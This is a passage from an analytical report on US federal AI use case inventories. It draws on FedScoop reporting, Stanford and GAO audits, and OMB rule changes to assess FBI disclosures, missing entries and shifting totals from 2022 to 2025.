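It is hard to tell from the 2025 inventory what became of Project Tyr. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) found that all but one of the FBI's deployed high-impact uses relied on systems from vendors the bureau did not name, so the FBI could have Rekognition in operation without the name appearing. The inventory's dates are also unreliable evidence. The three entries clearly labeled as facial recognition all had deployment dates in 2025, despite reports that the bureau had used the technology for years.

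DOJ may have had legal grounds for leaving names out. In a note to its 2024 *AI Inventory*, DOJ said it had withheld some law enforcement information under the standard it applies to FOIA requests, and had preferred releasing part of an entry to withholding all of it. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advised the White House, thought agencies were withholding too much. Its *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) recommended narrowing the exception for sensitive law enforcement uses and cited DOJ's 2022 disclosures, which filled one page and listed a single FBI system for analyzing crime tips.

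### What records requests added about the FBI's tip system

FedScoop investigated that tip system in 2024, using two versions of DOJ's inventory and the results of a records request. In an undated version, DOJ explained that the software scored tips so the most urgent would be "first in the queue for human review". In the 2023 version, DOJ disclosed that the FBI also scored social media posts sent to it, and that only posts above a certain score went forward for review. FBI staff may therefore never read some posts, rather than just reading them later.

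This seems to conflict with a public statement in 2024 by Jacqueline Maguire, who led the FBI's science and technology branch, that "we continue to have a human assess every tip". Her statement can be true only if posts below the cutoff do not count as tips, or if staff review them in some other way.

Emails in FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* add to the doubt. In September 2019 an FBI technology specialist wrote that the algorithms were "up and running" on the bureau's servers. The specialist warned colleagues not to expect the software to "catch everything" and cited two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow". The FBI redacted how staff had marked them, so the email does not show how serious the misses were. The specialist also called the sample very small, and the FBI may have changed the system before relying on it.

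In 2020 the FBI approved a public privacy assessment of the tip database that did not mention AI, but the emails also show that the algorithms had been on its servers since at least the previous September. Comparing inventory pages could not have revealed this, because agencies did not start publishing inventories until 2022.

Records requests can take months, and the agency decides what to redact before it releases anything. Here the FBI blacked out a section on "scores" that might have shown how well the software worked. DOJ would not tell FedScoop when it treats an AI program as an investigative technique, a category that FOIA allows agencies to withhold. The FBI at first refused to discuss the tool because it does not comment on documents released through records requests. When FedScoop pointed out that officials had already talked about the tool in public, the FBI again declined to comment.

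## How the findings compare with audits and later inventories

Two audits help establish how common the faults were, which FedScoop's reporting left open. Stanford researchers searched for the inventories of 220 agencies in late 2022, and GAO reported in December 2023 on what the largest civilian agencies' inventories contained.

### Stanford's search for missing inventories

Lawrence and colleagues started from a federal directory of 278 agencies and removed the military, the intelligence community and 19 independent regulators. They looked for an inventory from each of the remaining 220 by trying a standard web address, a general web search, the agency's own search function and AI.gov. They found none for 168 agencies, or 76 percent.

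That figure probably overstates the failure. Many of the 220 were small or were parts of larger departments, and some may have had no AI to list. The 2021 instructions did not say whether an agency with no AI had to post anything. The researchers therefore also looked separately at agencies that a 2020 study for the Administrative Conference had identified as users of AI. Of the 23 large agencies in this group, counting each department as one, 11 (48 percent) had no inventory. Those numbers are from the paper's table, but its text gives 11 as the number that had published one.

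Even the 48 percent is approximate, because the 2020 study included some projects that agencies had only considered. The researchers relied on that study to count HUD as a failure, and FedScoop later used it to question HUD's declaration, so the two findings are not fully independent.

The researchers also noticed that published inventories left out some uses. Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS, matches travelers' faces with a system called the Traveler Verification Service. The DHS inventory did not include the system, even though the agency had published six privacy assessments and a website about its use of biometrics at the border. Given that openness, secrecy is a poor explanation for the omission. The omission of TSA's facial recognition, which FedScoop reported in August 2023, was therefore not an isolated case.

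After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation. The Education Department was one of them, which is consistent with the February 2023 completion date it gave FedScoop.

### GAO's check of the entries

GAO reviewed the 23 civilian CFO Act agencies, three of which reported no AI uses for fiscal year 2022. It compared the other 20 agencies' OMB submissions with the CIO Council's instructions. Five had given complete information for every use, and 15 had gaps or errors. Thirteen agencies had left out required information, such as a use's stage or the office responsible, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack 'comprehensive and accurate' AI inventories, GAO report finds*. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned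 or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023) also mentions duplicates, which later turned up among the State Department's deleted rows.

The 20 agencies had reported 1,241 uses of AI. GAO could identify only 228 as in production. The stage of another 346, more than a quarter of the total, was unknown, so even with the full submissions GAO could not tell whether the agencies were using the AI.

GAO's findings support FedScoop's general picture of uneven, incomplete lists, but GAO looked only for missing information within entries, while FedScoop and the Stanford researchers also looked for missing entries. An agency could therefore pass GAO's check with a very short list. For example, GAO did not ask the Justice Department to correct its inventory, so the entries were presumably complete, yet the department's 2022 disclosures had filled only one page.

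The public versions could also mislead reporters. FedScoop's review found the Social Security Administration's entries sparse, but GAO asked for no corrections there either, so the agency may well have given OMB details that it left off its website. The Commerce Department and USAID had seemed more thorough, but GAO told both to add required information.

GAO also examined whether agencies had the unpublished plans for correcting or retiring AI that was inconsistent with the order. It told ten to develop, update or finish such a plan, which shows that a basic part of the process was unfinished at many large agencies. The three agencies that had assured FedScoop that all their uses were consistent were not among the ten, so the audit doesn't contradict them.

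All 15 of the audit's recommendations to correct inventories were still open in GAO's updates through August 2024. DHS and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had sent GAO their 2023 inventories, but GAO still found gaps in both. OPM published its recommendations on rotational programs in February 2024, more than two and a half years late.

### Explanations and proposals in autumn 2023

In comments to FedScoop, Lynne Parker blamed the slow start on timing, priorities and box-checking. She added that two other duties appeared unfinished: OMB's roadmap for AI policy and OPM's work on rotational programs. GAO made recommendations about both that December.

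Lawrence and colleagues put more weight on a shortage of expertise and committed leadership, made worse by vague rules. They also acknowledged that agencies might take an outgoing president's orders less seriously, which is similar to Parker's point about timing. That explains the slow start better than it explains the faults in 2023, because by then Congress had required the inventories by law and agencies had more detailed instructions.

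Parker's ideas for improving the inventories included having agencies sort their uses into categories. But Parker considered a consistent policy for applying the order's principles "more fundamental" than the inventories.

FedScoop's *Policy experts see missing pieces in agencies' AI use case disclosures* reported other proposals after the White House had combined more than 700 uses in one spreadsheet. The spreadsheet made agencies easier to compare, but its answers were not standardized, and it left out contractors that some agencies had named in their own lists. Ben Winters wanted a contract number or company name for each use to help people track spending. Frank Torres of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, asked for information about testing. Lawrence wanted agencies to keep old inventories online. Anna Blue, a researcher at the Responsible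 Artificial Intelligence Institute, proposed a process for the public to request more information.

Most of these changes would improve the entries agencies already publish. They would do little about systems that agencies leave out, which was the main problem FedScoop found in its August review.

### What OMB adopted, and what it later changed

OMB rewrote the rules in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10, which followed an executive order by President Biden, and issued detailed reporting instructions that August. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which kept the annual inventories and their public versions.

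The new system has features similar to several of the experts' proposals. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* describes new links from AI uses to contracts, and GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) describes the standard stages and topics for 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* includes the 2023 list. The table compares these changes with OMB's reporting instructions for 2025.

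| Proposal | 2024 inventory | 2025 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Identify vendors | Links to contracts and solicitations | Vendor's name, with no field for a contract number |
| Describe testing | Risk disclosures for rights- and safety-impacting uses | Testing and monitoring questions for deployed high-impact uses |
| Use a standard format | Standard stages and topics in a machine-readable file | Similar format, with different stages and topics |
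| Keep old lists available | 2023 list posted with the 2024 list | No requirement for agencies to keep old lists online |
| Mark retired uses | A "retired" stage | Agencies must list a retired use for one more year |

The 2025 rule on retired uses is weaker than OMB's draft 2024 ban on deleting them, because an agency can drop a use after listing it as retired once, or immediately if the use no longer meets the criteria for inclusion. Each use has a permanent identification number that should let people follow an entry even if its name changes, but OMB lets agencies omit it from their public inventories. Outsiders therefore still sometimes need archived pages to see what happened to an entry.

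For 2025, OMB also listed 20 common uses, including generating code, that agencies can report collectively. An agency could now report a use like the FAA's 2023 entry for "code writing assistance" without naming the tool or the office, as long as the use was not high-impact. Collective reporting is easier, but it would have hidden the details that prompted Heilweil's questions.

The rules on withholding became clearer. An agency cannot keep a use off its public list to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or an administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, it has to publish the rest. But the instructions still give the public no way to appeal, so the problem John Davisson raised in 2023 remains.

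There is little evidence that FedScoop's reporting caused any of these changes. In FedScoop's *Inventories to be 'more central part' of understanding how agencies use AI*, to which Heilweil contributed, Conrad Stosz of OMB said conversations with agencies had led to the improvements in the 2023 instructions. Agencies had asked for clearer definitions and exclusions. Stosz also said the variety of uses in the inventories had helped OMB draft its 2024 policy. FedScoop, the Stanford study, GAO, advocacy groups and members of Congress may all have added to the pressure.

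### What the government-wide totals count

The reported number of federal AI uses has risen a great deal, but the published totals are not directly comparable.

| Inventory | Uses | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | 1,241 | GAO's count of submissions from 20 large agencies |
| 2023 | 710 | Public consolidated inventory |
| 2024, first version | 1,757 | Public uses from 37 agencies |
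| 2024, revised | 2,133 | Public uses from 41 agencies, as of January 23, 2025 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | Public consolidated inventory from April 2026 |

GAO's count of 1,241 came from submissions to OMB, while the later count of 710 covers only public entries, so the drop does not show that agencies used less AI in 2023.

The size of the 2025 increase also depends on the baseline. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 percent, from 1,757 to 3,611. The lower figure is the first total for 2024, which Madison Alder reported in FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases*. OMB later raised that total to 2,133, which makes the increase about 69 percent. This matches the "nearly 70%" in Alder's FedScoop story on the 2025 inventory, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

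The revised baseline is better because the first was missing some agencies' lists, probably including the Justice Department's. The revision added 124 rights- or safety-impacting uses, raising the total from 227 to 351, and the Justice Department's entry in the revised table lists exactly 124. The department's 240 uses would also account for most of the 376 that OMB added. If the department's list was missing, the 105 percent figure counts a late submission as growth in AI use.

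Definitions can change the totals too. The Energy Department reported 45 uses in 2022, 178 in 2023, 79 in 2024 and 340 in 2025. It attributed the first increase to clearer instructions on what counted as research, though FedScoop found that the 2023 list seemed to include very few, if any, of the 2022 uses. Energy officials told GAO that the drop to 79 also came from a clarified definition of research, in the 2024 instructions. NASA officials gave the same reason for their agency's drop from 33 to 18.

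This explanation comes from the agencies, but it is plausible. OMB did change the instructions, and two research-heavy agencies reported fewer uses while most others in GAO's sample reported more. The effect was large enough to distort GAO's total for 11 agencies, which rose 94 percent, from 571 to 1,110. Without the Energy Department, it would have risen 162 percent.

In 2025 the totals rose instead. NASA's reported uses went from 18 to 425. Jennifer Dooren, a NASA spokeswoman, told FedScoop that there had been no major change in the agency's actual use of AI and that NASA was now including research it had not previously reported. The 2025 instructions specifically include research meant to produce a particular AI application for the agency, while OMB's summary of the 2024 exclusions does not mention this exception. The same change might explain some of the Energy Department's rise to 340,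 though the department has not publicly given a reason.

Even without NASA and the Energy Department, the total still rose about 40 percent, from 2,036 in the revised 2024 inventory to 2,846 in 2025. Some of that increase must reflect real adoption. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analyzed the 2025 inventory, told FedScoop that better reporting and new uses had probably both contributed.

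The 3,611 reported uses include some that were not in operation. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 and had retired about 9 percent of the total, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The number of agencies is also unclear. OMB reported 56 submissions, but FedScoop described roughly 40 agencies in the published list, possibly because some of the 56 had nothing to report individually.

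### The inventories in 2026

Late inventories are easier to identify than they were in 2023, because OMB set a public deadline. Agencies had to post their 2025 inventories by January 28, 2026, which OMB had pushed back from December 2 because of a government shutdown. The EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) gives February 10 as its first release date, so it was 13 days late. The EPA also dates its later revisions. OMB encourages agencies to update their inventories during the year but does not require them to explain what they changed, and DHS did not explain several changes in its July 2026 update.

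Disputes have shifted toward how agencies classify their AI uses. High-impact uses made up 12 percent of the 2025 inventory, compared with about 16 percent for rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024. OMB had changed the criteria, so the lower share does not show that agencies' AI became less risky. Agencies initially presumed another 110 uses were high-impact, then decided they were not. Many said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test Wirtschafter called "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop.

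An agency can use that test to exclude a system that strongly influences decisions but leaves the final step to an employee. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses or end them. Around that date, several agencies added details to their inventories, and some removed high-impact labels.

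Not every inventory has become more detailed. Friedler pointed out that the VA explained in its 2024 inventory how it was managing risks to veterans, but said less about this in 2025. The department may still have the same safeguards, but readers have less evidence of them.

The SBA's 2023 inventory omitted its AI for vetting loan applications, and the agency was still facing criticism in September 2026. Matt Bracken's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the SBA's inspector general called for an AI governance board, a strategy for generative AI and better classification of high-impact uses.
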